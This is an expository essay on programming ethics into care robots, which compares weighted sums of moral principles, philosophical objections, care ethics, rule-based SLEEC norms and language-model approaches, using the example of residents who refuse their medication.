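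The apple game contains a safeguard of this kind. An agent that has enough apples gets a penalty of 1 for taking one from the donation box, which is more than the 0.7 it earns for giving one. Without the penalty, it could collect praise indefinitely by donating the same apple and taking it back. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues separate penalties from praise to keep an agent from piling up praiseworthy actions while ignoring norms. But their final formula adds the two with equal weight, so if no policy does best on both, enough praise can still outweigh the penalty for a violation.

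### Care values in the movements of real robots

The experiments with rubbish, cars and apples were all simulated. Work on real care robots has mostly concerned simpler behaviour. For example, the Andersons' Nao prototype ranked a few actions with a learned rule. *Design of a Robotic Therapy Companion from a Value-Sensitive and Technical Perspective* (Zhong, Gachnang and Schmiedel, 2024) outlines how a humanoid robot for elderly care might act on people's values using control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by feedback. The paper presents a plan but does not test it.

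*From Moral Will to Moral Skill* (Landuyt, 2026), a thesis from Delft, incorporates care values into the motion planning of TIAGo, a wheeled robot with arms. Landuyt worked at a Dutch robotics company, and the robot's task was to carry goods along corridors without disturbing people, so the study did not involve medicine. Landuyt interviewed 19 people, including engineers and care workers, and translated their values into technical requirements. For example, responsiveness became a requirement that people be able to tell from the robot's movements where it was going.

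The planner generates 250 possible paths every twentieth of a second and looks three seconds ahead. It gives each path a cost that combines progress towards the goal, distance from obstacles and how clearly the robot keeps to one side of a person. This cost is a weighted sum like Pontier and Hoorn's, recalculated continuously. In the code the project had inherited, Landuyt found a weight of 2 for progress and −11 for keeping to one side. The negative weight acts as a reward because the planner minimises cost. Both weights were fixed in the program, so changing them meant editing the code.

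Landuyt concludes that the robot valued politeness 5.5 times as much as efficiency. The weights alone don't show this, because the effect of each also depends on how much its term varies from path to path. The discovery is still a useful warning, because someone had made an ethical choice where no nurse or manager would see it.

Two other technical details mattered as much as the weights. TIAGo can slide sideways, which is efficient but gives people no sign of where it is heading, so Landuyt made it turn before moving. The robot's simulated sensors also often failed to detect the walking people in the standard simulator. A weight on politeness can't affect how a robot treats people it doesn't detect, so Landuyt had to write extra software to pass their positions to the planner.

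Twenty people then compared the new planner with a standard one in three situations: a busy corridor, a narrow passage and an emergency. They included seven care workers, four support staff, three engineers, three managers and a doctor. Only two represented users or support services, so the results are limited evidence of what residents would prefer.

In the two ordinary situations, people from hospitals preferred the standard planner, which stayed on its path and was predictable. They often found the new planner erratic or inefficient. People from elderly care preferred the new planner because it moved aside for residents, and they found the standard robot unresponsive because it stopped and waited. In the emergency, nearly everyone preferred the new planner.

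The measurements were mixed too. The new planner moved much more smoothly, but in the narrow passage it took a less direct route, and it often came within 45 centimetres of people, which the study classed as intimate distance. A designer who judged good care by smoothness alone would have chosen the new planner for both settings, against the hospital staff's wishes.

Landuyt recommends separate settings for hospitals and care homes, but gives contradictory advice about how far the robot should stay from people. In a table in the thesis, the robot should keep a wide distance in care homes and may pass closely in hospitals, while a later list recommends the reverse.

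## Can numbers capture what the principles mean?

Better test cases, sensors or training might solve many of the problems described so far, but some philosophers object to representing moral principles with numbers at all. They argue that principles such as autonomy and beneficence do not behave like quantities, so even perfect scores and carefully chosen weights would misrepresent them. These objections vary in strength. Numbers can reproduce a very wide range of moral decisions, though a weighted sum can reproduce only some of them, and no numerical method of either kind records why a decision was right.

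### When a ranking can be turned into numbers

Suppose a robot has five possible responses when a patient refuses a pill, and a group of carers ranks them from worst to best. A programmer can number the responses from 0 to 4 in that order, and a robot that picks the highest number will always do what the carers consider best.

Numbers can represent a ranking of any finite list of options if the ranking meets two conditions. It must be complete, meaning that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. It must also be consistent, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The MedEthEx rule that ranked three actions in a circle breaks the second condition, so no numbers can represent it.

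The numbers can represent a ranking without measuring anything. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a shopper choosing between bundles of apples and oranges, where the numbers only have to keep the bundles in the shopper's order of preference. Similarly, someone who thinks moral duties are nothing like quantities could still number the options, as long as their verdicts form a complete and consistent ranking.

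A weighted sum also requires that the trade-off between two principles not depend on a third, because each principle adds its own amount to the total whatever the scores on the others. Suppose carers compare two morning routines for a resident. One lets her get up when she likes, which is worth a. The other fixes the time so that someone can steady her, which is worth n. On days when she has an outing to the garden, worth b, the carers prefer the safer routine. On days without one, they prefer to let her choose, because she has so little else to decide. The first preference requires n + b > a + b and the second requires a > n. Since b cancels out, these inequalities contradict each other, and no choice of weights or scales will reproduce both preferences.

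The ethicists' six verdicts on refused treatment do meet this condition. The only reason a plain weighted sum can't reproduce them is that its scores are evenly spaced, and making the top step of the autonomy scale larger fixes this. The carers' preferences would need a bigger change, such as an extra term that makes freedom count for more on days without an outing. The formula would still be numerical, but autonomy would no longer have a single weight.

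### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Some philosophers deny that every pair of options can be ranked morally. Suppose a resident with advanced dementia is in pain an hour before her grandson visits, and she shows no preference about her painkiller. If the robot offers it now, she will be comfortable but too drowsy to enjoy the visit. If it waits, she will be alert but sore. A carer who knows all this may think that neither option is better.

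The options are not exactly equal. Suppose the robot can also bring her favourite yoghurt with the tablet, which is slightly better than bringing the tablet alone. If the original options were equal, adding the yoghurt would make offering the tablet now better than waiting. But the carer still thinks that neither option is better.

The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets it out in this form:

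1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is not better than B, worse than B or equal to it.

The best-known example of a hard comparison, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is the choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. But Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, also includes conflicts between moral requirements, such as when keeping a promise conflicts with avoiding unnecessary pain.

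Wang calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equal. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, instead uses the word for values that have no common unit of measurement. She points out that people can often rank things without such a unit. A nurse can judge that a stroke is worse than an unwanted reminder without knowing how many reminders would be as bad as a stroke. A robot might therefore be able to rank its options even if, as people often complain, nobody can measure dignity in units.

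The small-improvement argument is more serious because it challenges the ranking itself. Wang concludes that a weighted sum cannot identify such a case, since any two totals are either equal or unequal. Suppose offering the painkiller scores 0.5 on non-maleficence, because it prevents pain, and −0.5 on beneficence, because it spoils the visit. Waiting has the opposite scores. With Pontier and Hoorn's weights, offering it totals 0.11 and waiting −0.11. The robot offers the painkiller, and the calculation does not show that the carers found the choice hard.

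Philosophers disagree about what the argument proves. John Broome thinks "better" is vague in the way "bald" is, so in some cases it is indeterminate which option is better. Others think one option is better or the two are equal, but people can't tell which of these is true. Chang holds that the options are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, point out that her view would make a robot's task harder than the other views would, because parity does not carry over from one pair to the next. For example, waiting is on a par with offering the tablet alone and with offering it with yoghurt, but those two are not on a par with each other.

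Numbers can still represent this pattern if the robot uses several sets of weights and prefers one option only when every set favours it. Weights of 0.74 for non-maleficence and 0.52 for beneficence favour offering the painkiller, while weights of 0.2 and 0.9 favour waiting, and both sets reproduce all six of the ethicists' verdicts. Suppose the yoghurt raises the beneficence score for offering the tablet from −0.5 to −0.45. Both sets then rank the tablet with yoghurt above the tablet alone, but one still favours offering it now and the other favours waiting, so all three premises of the argument hold.

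The argument therefore counts against relying on a single total, but not against numbers in general. But the robot still couldn't determine whether the sets of weights give different results because the choice itself is hard or because its designers don't know the right weights. Wang treats these as different problems because a choice can stay hard even when someone knows all the facts.

The robot must also act before the grandson arrives. Chang thinks people can settle a hard choice by committing to one option. She says in an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026) that she wants AI systems to recognise hard choices and present them to people.

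Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that designers can make the commitment in advance. If a robot always puts comfort before visits, it no longer treats the original choice as hard, but the difficulty may return when a visit is slightly more important than usual. They also consider letting the robot toss a coin between options that are both good enough. That seems acceptable for timing a painkiller, but it would be harder to defend to a family if the choice were about a drug that might prolong her life.

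### When the same fact counts the other way

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that a fact that favours an action in one case may count against it in another, or not matter at all. This view is called holism about reasons. Laitinen and Sahlgren, citing Dancy's 1993 book *Moral Reasons*, give the example of lying, which is usually bad but can be good in Contraband, a game that depends on bluffing. If Dancy is right, there may be no constant weight for honesty or anything else.

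The effect of a refusal can also reverse. Normally, a resident's "no" is a reason against asking her again. But suppose she is always groggy when she wakes up and has told the robot to treat a "no" before breakfast as a request to come back at nine. That "no" is a reason to ask again. Pontier and Hoorn's program gives trying again −0.5 on autonomy in every case, so it would get this one wrong.

A defender of weights can reply that only the score needs to change. Coming back at nine respects the resident's autonomy, so it should score above zero for autonomy, which can keep its weight of 1. Similarly, people who play Contraband have agreed to the bluffing, so a bluff doesn't betray their trust. On this view, the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another, while the principles stay the same.

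This is a good reply, but it leaves more of the moral judgement to whoever sets the scores. In an extreme case, a designer could decide which action is right, score it 1 on every principle and score the alternative −1. Any positive weights would then select the action the designer had already chosen. The claim that a weight is constant therefore means little unless there are independent rules for setting the scores.

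Some reversals may also affect the principles themselves. Suppose a resident enjoys watching her neighbour suffer when he doesn't get his painkillers. Her enjoyment is a benefit to her, so a fixed positive weight for beneficence makes it a small reason to withhold his painkillers. Most people would say her enjoyment is no reason to do so, and some would say it makes withholding them worse.

A designer could handle this with a term that cancels any benefit someone gets from another person's suffering. With enough such terms, a formula can reproduce any pattern of verdicts, but the number needed can grow quickly. The Andersons' Nao prototype used ten yes-or-no facts, and a formula that allows for every combination of them needs up to 1,024 terms. With 20 facts, the maximum is more than a million. A formula that long would be little more than a list of answers, and a relative could no longer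 tell from its weights what the robot generally treats as important.

Holism is therefore a bigger problem for short formulas than for numbers. How serious the problem is depends on how many exceptions arise in everyday care, and nobody seems to have counted them. Page's students, whose general weights barely predicted their judgements of particular cases, provide weak evidence that there are many exceptions. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (2024) discusses a related challenge to the four principles, the thesis that ethics cannot be codified.

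### Duties that limit what a robot may do

A weighted sum treats harm as an amount to minimize. Many philosophers instead think the duty not to harm people limits what anyone may do, even for a good purpose. Suppose two residents are having severe asthma attacks, and the robot can bring their inhalers in time only by pushing past a frail man, who will fall. His injury would be as bad as what each of them would suffer without an inhaler.

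If each harm scores −1 and non-maleficence has a weight of 0.74, pushing past the man totals −0.74 and waiting totals −1.48, so the robot knocks him over. Someone who sees the duty as a limit would object that the robot would injure the man by pushing past him, but would only fail to prevent harm to the others by waiting. Pontier and Hoorn's scores do not reflect this distinction, as the euthanasia example showed.

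Chang describes two ways a duty could take priority. It might outweigh any amount of benefit, which is the view of the strictest deontologists (philosophers who think some acts are wrong even when they have the best results). More moderate deontologists think a duty outweighs benefits only up to a threshold, so breaking it might be justified to prevent a nuclear catastrophe.

A large weight can imitate strict priority as long as the other scores have limits. Suppose a designer adds a fourth score, which is −1 if the robot itself injures someone and 0 otherwise. With Pontier and Hoorn's weights, the other three principles can create a difference of at most 2 × (1 + 0.74 + 0.52) = 4.52 between two actions' totals. The bonus for respecting a fully autonomous decision can add another 2. If the weight for causing injury is above 6.52, nothing else can outweigh an injury. With a smaller weight,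 the robot would injure someone only if the gain were large enough, which is roughly the moderate position.

The designer has to recalculate this weight whenever the scale changes. If the robot adds up the scores of ten residents, the other considerations could outweigh an injury by up to 65.2, so a weight of 7 would no longer be enough. A weight of 7 would also be too low if the robot must never cause a bruise and a bruise counts as a tenth of an injury. If injuries can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight rules them all out. A care home wouldn't want to rule them all out, because lifting a frail person out of bed can bruise her.

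Even a very large weight makes a robot minimize violations rather than rule them out. Suppose that several robots in a home share a single total, with a large penalty for deceiving residents. The plan with the best total might have one robot deceive a resident so that two others don't have to. If deception is off limits, each robot has to refrain from it, whatever the others do. A designer could get closer to this by giving each robot its own total.

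Numbers can therefore express many limits, provided someone has already decided what counts as doing harm. That can be hard to decide, for example when a robot that has replaced a nurse's morning visit ignores a missed dose.

### What happens to the reasons

Beauchamp and Childress object to fixed weights for a different reason. In an editorial marking forty years of *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, they reject the common criticism that their approach puts autonomy above the other principles, and write that autonomy has "no more and no less weight than the others in the abstract". They settle conflicts between principles by specification and balancing.

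Specification means adding detail to a principle until it can guide action in a particular kind of situation. Beauchamp's *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* gives the example of doctors who also do research, and so have duties to both present and future patients. One specification forbids them to use their own patients in research. Another allows it if they tell the patients about both roles and any conflict of interest. In the nursing home, respect for autonomy might become a rule that a robot could follow without any weights: "do not ask again once a resident has explained her refusal, unless her explanation rests on a mistake about whether she has taken the tablet".

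Balancing means judging which principle matters more in the case at hand and giving reasons for that judgement. Tomlinson, in *Balancing Principles in Beauchamp and Childress*, quotes the conditions that the two philosophers set for overriding a principle. Applied to a robot that reports a refusal to a nurse, they require that:

- there are better reasons for reporting it than for keeping quiet
- reporting it has a realistic chance of getting her the medicine
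- no morally preferable alternative is available
- the robot intrudes on her autonomy as little as it can
- the robot tries to limit the bad effects of the intrusion

A stored weight contains none of this reasoning. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006) similarly criticizes specified rules for stating the conclusion of an argument without the reasoning behind it. One such rule requires doctors to follow a patient's advance directive whenever it is clear and relevant. But a patient may change her mind while she is still competent and forget to update the document. A doctor who knows that the rule is meant to protect her autonomy can see that following it would defeat its purpose. A weight of 0.74 gives even less guidance than the rule, because the number doesn't show what it is for.

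Tomlinson's article contains the best reply to this objection, although it doesn't discuss robots. In one of Beauchamp and Childress's examples, a doctor breaks a promise to take her son to the library because a patient will die without her. They call the emergency a good and sufficient reason. Tomlinson accepts that the emergency explains her choice, but argues that they give no reason why saving a life outweighs keeping a promise. The last four of their conditions can show that a conflict is unavoidable, but not which side should prevail. If human balancing also ends in a judgement that nobody can justify further, a designer who writes down a weight of 0.74 at least states that judgement openly.

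However, a nurse makes that judgement after meeting the resident, while a designer makes it in advance for everyone. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* also argues that judgements that look like bare intuition are often habits that people could give good reasons for if asked. A designer could record such reasons beside each weight, for example that 0.74 assumes a missed dose can't wait until the evening. Staff could then change the weight when the assumption fails, but the robot would keep using 0.74 until they did.

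*Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues that specifying and balancing the four principles both depend on a theory of what is good and bad for people, which the principles don't supply. If so, assigning numerical weights to beneficence and non-maleficence also requires such a theory.

Most of the conditions in Tomlinson's analysis are about finding a less intrusive alternative, and a weighted sum can choose one only if it is on the robot's list of actions. Designers may therefore help a resident more by adding an action, such as "show her the tablet that is still in the box", than they could by adjusting the weights.

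### Care as attention and response

Care ethics starts from relationships and people's needs instead of general principles. In the version developed by the political theorist Joan Tronto, as Pirni and colleagues describe it, care has four phases, each with its own moral quality:

- noticing that someone has a need, which takes attentiveness
- accepting responsibility for meeting it
- doing the work, which takes competence
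- seeing how the person responds to the care, which takes responsiveness

Tronto later added a fifth phase, "caring with", in which the citizens of a democracy look after one another and build up trust.

Suppose a resident refuses her tablets three mornings in a row. An attentive carer notices that she is also leaving her toast, looks into it and finds that her new dentures hurt. The carer has them adjusted and watches how she manages the next day, when she takes her tablets. The carer never has to weigh autonomy against beneficence, because there is no real conflict between them. A robot using the weighted sum would start with two options, accepting the refusal or trying again, and calculate which was better.

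Care ethicists think much of the moral work is done before anyone could fill in a table of scores. Aimee van Wynsberghe, who applies Tronto's ideas to care robots, therefore combines care ethics with value-sensitive design, a method for considering human values while designing technology. Counting a robot's contact with a resident would not be enough, because the GenEth program's duty to maximise interaction could reward the robot for talking to her ten times a day even if it never noticed the toast.

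The main reply is that care ethics also has to deal with conflict. Tronto acknowledges that resolving conflicts in care takes more than telling people to be attentive, responsible, competent and responsive. If two residents need the only nurse at the same time, paying close attention to both may make the choice more painful without settling it. Pirni and colleagues respond by adding two guiding principles, autonomy and vulnerability, to care ethics. They think these principles can help justify what a carer does while leaving room for the particular relationship.

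The two approaches can therefore work at different stages of design. Care ethics can help designers decide what the robot looks for, what it can do about a refusal and whether it checks the result, while weights settle the conflicts that remain. Tronto also holds that carers can't excuse incompetence by appealing to a code of professional ethics. By that standard, a robot that reliably noticed sore gums would do better on competence than a kind carer who missed them, even if the robot felt no concern for the resident.

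### One duty instead of several

In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, Lucas and Comstock (2015) argue instead that a robot needs only one duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare. Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough, given the time and effort needed to look for a better one. They define welfare as happiness, which they assume is the only thing that is good in itself, and they count everyone's happiness equally. They reason that people have this one overriding duty and that machines have the same duties as people.

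HedonMed is an imagined future alternative to EthEl, the Andersons' reminder robot. It would respect most refusals because people are happier when they feel in control of their lives. But on rare occasions it would override even a fully autonomous refusal for the patient's welfare. It might do so with the man who refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds, although the ethicists would accept his decision.

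HedonMed would need a great deal of information. When it lacked information or time, it would fall back on everyday moral rules, an idea Lucas and Comstock take from the British philosopher R. M. Hare. They expect it to behave much like EthEl at first and to diverge as it learns more about what makes people happy. They said the technology to run it fully did not yet exist.

Lucas and Comstock also consider the objection that moral values can't have prices. If John is fifteen minutes late for George's wedding and offers him $15 in compensation, George will be offended, and not because the sum is too small. They reply that anyone who programs ethics into a machine faces this difficulty, however many duties the machine has. They add that patients find it odd to rate their pain from 1 to 10 but usually manage it.

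The pain scale supports them less than they suggest. A patient who answers "six" is comparing her pain with other pain, but HedonMed would need a measure of how much pain would be as bad as losing control over her treatment. Reducing everything to one duty therefore doesn't get rid of the weights. The weight of autonomy becomes an estimate of how much happiness people lose when others overrule them. One advantage is that researchers could in principle investigate this by studying people's lives. Pontier and Hoorn treat their total as an estimate of everyone's well-being, so in this respect their program is closer to HedonMed than to Ross.

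Defenders of several duties have good answers to the rest of the argument. Lucas and Comstock accuse the Andersons of begging the question by assuming that the exceptions people make in everyday morality are justified. But Lucas and Comstock assume that only happiness is good in itself, which begs the question against anyone who thinks that a patient may refuse treatment even if refusing makes her less happy. They say they don't have space to defend their general theory at length.

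A robot will almost never know all the effects of accepting a refusal, so HedonMed would mostly follow its fallback rules. Lucas and Comstock insist that these rules are only temporary guides, whereas Ross thought that the basic duties were self-evident. Even so, a resident who refuses a pill might see the robot respond the same way on either view.

She might care more about why the robot leaves her alone. Lucas and Comstock reassure readers that HedonMed would avoid decisions so inhumane that people would switch it off, because it would count that reaction among the consequences. But then her refusal is protected partly by how other people would react if the robot overrode it. If several duties bind the robot, her refusal counts even when nobody else would object.

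### Reproducing a verdict and understanding it

A robot reproduces the ethicists' verdict if it chooses the same action. To understand the verdict, it would also have to grasp why the action is right and which changes would make it wrong. Suppose a nurse and a robot both accept a man's refusal of an antibiotic on religious grounds. He then mentions that his brother will stop visiting him if he takes the antibiotic. The nurse sees that his decision may not be free and asks him about it in private. The robot reacts only if someone has provided an input for family pressure and it classifies the remark as an example.

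Understanding also affects what happens after the decision. Chang explains that when one value can't make up for the loss of another, choosing the better option still leaves a loss. A single total hides this loss, because calling a nurse could win by 0.2 whether the robot overrode a strong wish or no wish at all. Ross would have expected an apology for overriding a strong wish. A programmer could achieve something similar by keeping the separate scores and having the robot apologise whenever its chosen action scores below zero on autonomy.

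Much of what a nurse does through understanding can be programmed piece by piece, and for some jobs that is enough. A dispenser that raises an alarm about every missed dose understands nothing, but it works adequately because a person deals with the alarm. If a robot always responds well to a resident's refusals, she has little reason to complain that it doesn't understand them.

It is hard to know that a robot will always respond well. Different sets of weights match all six test cases but give different verdicts on a resident who mistakenly refuses her blood thinner, so matching past cases is poor evidence about a new kind of case. People who understand a verdict can often tell when the reason for it no longer applies. A robot doesn't need to understand morality as a person does, but if it is unsupervised, it needs some reliable way to tell when that reason no longer applies.

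Language models make this harder to judge. As Wang notes, they can discuss the considerations on both sides and call a choice hard. A robot that uses one could explain convincingly why it accepted a refusal, even if a stored weight had determined the decision. A tester could check the explanation by changing the fact it cites and seeing whether the robot's decision changes.

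## What could replace or limit the weights?

Designers can rely much less on the weights if they forbid some actions outright, write rules with exceptions, use a language model that weighs the principles in words, or have the robot fetch a person. All of these designs still use numbers, as cut-offs, time limits or counts of refusals. Many of these numbers are easier to discuss than a weight of 0.74, since any nurse can have an opinion about whether ten refusals are too many.

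### Limits first, weights afterwards

A strict order of priority needs no weights. The robot compares two actions on the most important principle and looks at the next principle only if they tie. Whichever order the designer picks, the robot matches the ethicists in only three of Pontier and Hoorn's six cases. It accepts every refusal if autonomy comes first, challenges every refusal if beneficence comes first, and challenges both religious patients if non-maleficence comes first.

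The robot would do better with a single limit, that it may never press a patient whose refusal is fully autonomous. If it used the published weights to choose among the remaining actions, it would match all six verdicts. The limit would hold whatever the weighted totals were. The bonus rule imposed the same limit indirectly, through the sum, so a designer could break it by accident, for example by adding justice to the sum.

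The danger to the resident still counts when the robot chooses among the permitted actions. Suppose she has refused her heart drug for good reasons, and the robot can either leave her alone until tomorrow or look in at noon without mentioning the drug. Looking in scores 0.1 worse on autonomy but would prevent a fifth of the harm, because someone would notice sooner if she fell ill. That benefit is 0.74 × 0.2 ≈ 0.15, which outweighs the loss of autonomy, so the robot looks in. If she had refused a vitamin, the robot would leave her alone because the harm prevented would be too small to justify the visit.

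The designer still has to decide how sure the robot must be that a refusal is fully autonomous before the limit applies. With a cut-off of 80%, the robot leaves a patient alone if it is 81% sure and presses him if it is 79% sure. Under the bonus rule, the required certainty rose with the danger. To keep that feature, the designer would need a different cut-off for each level of danger.

Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015) describes an early robot that simulated the consequences of each possible next action, then chose one using built-in rules for minimising harm. Its co-designer, the roboticist Alan Winfield, called it an "ethical zombie" because it had no choice about its rules and could not justify a decision afterwards. Those rules cover only harm, so a robot with no others would have no basis for accepting a person's refusal of care when refusing is dangerous.

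### Deriving the limits from logic

Someone has to choose the limits. The Andersons took their verdicts from ethicists, but Hooker and Kim argued in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018) that this was a mistake. They wrote that an intuition isn't an argument and that experiments show it can be swayed by morally irrelevant details. They also doubted that professional ethicists have better intuitions than other people, although they conceded that the review they cited compared ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and did not test their intuitions directly. It is also odd to train machines on human intuition if people build them partly to avoid human error.

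The Andersons would keep machines from deciding cases on which ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim's most practical objection is that "not making a choice is itself a choice", which is certainly true for a robot whose patient refuses a pill.

They also object to scoring autonomy. In their example, a company could please ten thousand shareholders by giving false evidence that sends an innocent manager to prison. If each shareholder's benefit counts as 1, the violation of the manager's autonomy must score −10,001 to rule this out. With one shareholder, −2 would be enough, even though the wrong done to the manager is the same. This is a good objection to adding up benefits across people, but it is weaker against the Andersons' learned rule, which doesn't add anything up.

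Hooker and Kim start instead from the idea that every action has reasons, so that it has the form "if these conditions hold, do this". They call this an action plan and apply three tests to it:

- **Generalisation:** the agent must be able to believe that the plan would still work if everyone with the same reasons acted on it. Lying whenever it is convenient fails, because nobody would believe the lies.
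- **Joint autonomy:** the plan must not interfere with other people's plans, for example by coercing or injuring them.
- **Utility:** among the plans that pass the other two tests, the agent must choose one that it can reasonably believe does at least as much good as any other.

The second test depends on the conditions people attach to their plans. Suppose a pedestrian plans to cross the road if no car is coming. Dragging her back from an empty road would interfere with that plan, but pulling her out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed would not, because she never planned to cross in front of one.

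This test works well for the resident who mistakenly refuses her blood thinner. She plans to refuse a second tablet if she has already had one, but she hasn't, so the robot doesn't interfere with her plan by showing her the tablet in the box and asking again. If she refuses a drug because it really does make her ill, forcing it on her would interfere, so the test distinguishes the two refusals without scoring either.

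Hooker and Kim apply the tests to one of the Andersons' cases, in which a patient refuses a medicine that would only make him more comfortable. The Andersons say the machine should not notify the overseer. Hooker and Kim say that notifying doesn't violate the patient's autonomy, because it doesn't stop him from doing anything he plans to do. Preferring that nobody knows doesn't count as a plan. They assume that notifying does more good, so their tests favour it.

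They then change the case so that the patient loses some privileges if he is reported. Reporting him without his consent would interfere with his plans, but it is acceptable if he agreed to the policy when he entered the home. Staff would have to discuss the policy with him, and he would need a realistic alternative to agreeing.

If a resident plans to keep his refusal secret, however, even a report without penalties interferes with that plan, so the verdict depends on how someone describes the plan. The second test also doesn't limit reminders. A fifth reminder in ten minutes doesn't stop a resident from doing anything, so only the utility test can rule it out. Someone then has to estimate how much annoyance would cancel out the benefit of a dose, and that estimate is another numerical weight.

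### Rules with exceptions

Ethicists, lawyers, clinicians and future users can also write the robot's rules together. Researchers at York and elsewhere have developed a method for writing these SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. Each rule has the form "when this happens, do that, unless…" and may include a time limit.

Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, wrote such rules for a care robot whose user refuses medicine:

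| Medicine refused | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Critical and urgent, such as an asthma inhaler | Gives the medicine and calls support within 1 minute |
| Critical but less urgent, such as an antibiotic | Gives the medicine and calls support within 2 hours |
| Not critical, such as a vitamin | Does not give it, and counts the refusal |
| Not critical, refused 10 times in a row | Calls support and restarts the count |

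A relative can read this table and predict what the robot will do, which is hard with three weights and a set of scores. But the numbers 1, 2 and 10 have replaced the weights and matter just as much. If a resident has permanently decided against vitamins, the robot will report her after every tenth refusal.

The rules for critical medicines have a more serious fault. They require the robot to give the medicine despite a refusal, with no exception for a patient who understands the danger. Taken literally, they would require the robot to override the religious patient who refuses a life-saving antibiotic. Townsend and colleagues offer the rules as an illustration and still plan to consult clinicians, carers and patients, who would probably add an exception for fully autonomous refusals. The robot would then need a way to recognise such a refusal, which is the same problem that made the autonomy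 score so hard to measure.

Translation into code can also change a rule. Under the plain English rule for less urgent medicines, the robot must "stand off for 2 h" before giving the medicine. Under the coded version, it must act within two hours, so it could act at once.

When a rule has several exceptions, their order can rank them. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) follows the convention that the last exception takes priority. In a standard example, a robot opens the curtains when a user asks, unless the user is undressed. A second exception ranks distress above privacy, so the robot opens them anyway if the undressed user is highly distressed.

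### Checking the rules before anyone relies on them

Computers can search such rules for contradictions. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, show this with a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. One rule tells the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another tells it to call within four minutes if the user is lying on the floor, but forbids the call for a time if the user doesn't agree. If the user falls and declines help, and the smoke alarm then goes off, the robot can't obey both rules.

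Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute. That removes the contradiction, but it also weakens the user's refusal on days without a fire. An exception for smoke alarms would have kept the longer ban on those days. Programmers who repair a conflict by changing a time limit can therefore change the balance between autonomy and safety without meaning to.

The checking tools found another fault in the rule about falls. The robot would never call for help if the user was unconscious, because an unconscious person can't agree to it. The researchers added a condition that the user must be responsive, so the robot must ask "Are you okay?" and recognise a reply. The Andersons' ethicist drew a similar distinction for medicine reminders.

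The researchers also checked the rules against a design in which the robot finished fetching ingredients before dealing with a fall. The program produced a sequence of events in which help came too late. Calinescu and colleagues would cancel a robot whose design can't pass such checks, and they count that as a good outcome. But the checks can't find an exception that nobody thought of, and the researchers acknowledge that it is hard to say when a set of rules is complete.

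Words such as "highly distressed" reintroduce scores into the rules. Assadi and Inverardi (2026) turn such terms into degrees between 0 and 1 in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*. To determine whether someone is dressed, their program adds up values for garments and compares the sum with a threshold of 0.8. In their example, a top counts 0.4 and trousers 0.5, so together they pass. They propose to estimate distress from age, blood pressure, temperature and heart rate.

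Suppose a home adds the exception "stop asking if the resident is highly distressed", and the robot judges distress by heart rate. Some heart drugs slow the pulse, so a resident taking one could be very upset without her heart rate showing it. The robot would then keep asking, even though the rule itself is sensible.

### Cases from several moral theories

In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues doubt that one moral theory will ever suit every situation. They designed a robot that keeps separate collections of cases for utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care, virtue ethics and the moral views of ordinary people. To fill these collections, in 2020 they surveyed 100 members of the public and received 22 valid responses from ethics experts.

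Their example is a small humanoid robot that helps an older person practise sorting pills. When the person makes mistakes, the robot can say so or give false encouragement. It works in three steps:

1. It notes whether the person is doing acceptably or poorly, and whether they are calm or frustrated.
2. In the collection for the chosen theory, it finds the case most like the present one, for example by measuring the distance between their features.
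3. It picks an action at random, with probabilities taken from the survey answers.

For a refused pill, the features might be whether the drug is critical and whether the resident understands her decision. The robot avoids having to merge theories that disagree about what makes an action right. But someone has to choose which theory's cases it uses, which amounts to giving that theory a weight of 1 and the rest 0. The distance between cases also contains weights, because a difference in understanding counts as much as a difference in how critical the drug is unless a designer changes the scale.

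Choosing an answer at random is harder to defend. If 70% of the answers for some case favour asking again, the robot asks again on about seven mornings out of ten and on the other three it gives up, even though nothing about the resident has changed. Always choosing the majority's answer would at least treat her consistently. Chen and colleagues were still planning to test the design with people.

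### Principles weighed in words

A language model can process a resident's own words without anyone first turning them into scores. *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026) compares chatbots with the kind of network used in METHAD, which Meier helped to build. People can inspect METHAD's weights, but it outputs a number without reasons. A chatbot gives reasons, but they may not be what produced its answer, and its makers' safety rules often prevent it from giving a definite answer.

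Meier discusses a 2023 test of ChatGPT on the case of a woman in labour who refuses a caesarean section, although a complication puts her and the baby at risk. ChatGPT handled beneficence and justice well, but repeatedly confused what the woman wanted with what her doctors recommended. It also implied that overriding her for her own sake was no different from overriding her to protect the baby. Meier holds that a competent patient may refuse treatment when only she bears the consequences.

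Pontier and Hoorn's plain sum and METHAD both also had trouble with refusals by competent patients. Meier would like a tool that gives both a precise verdict and the reasons for it, but thinks real decisions are best left to people for now.

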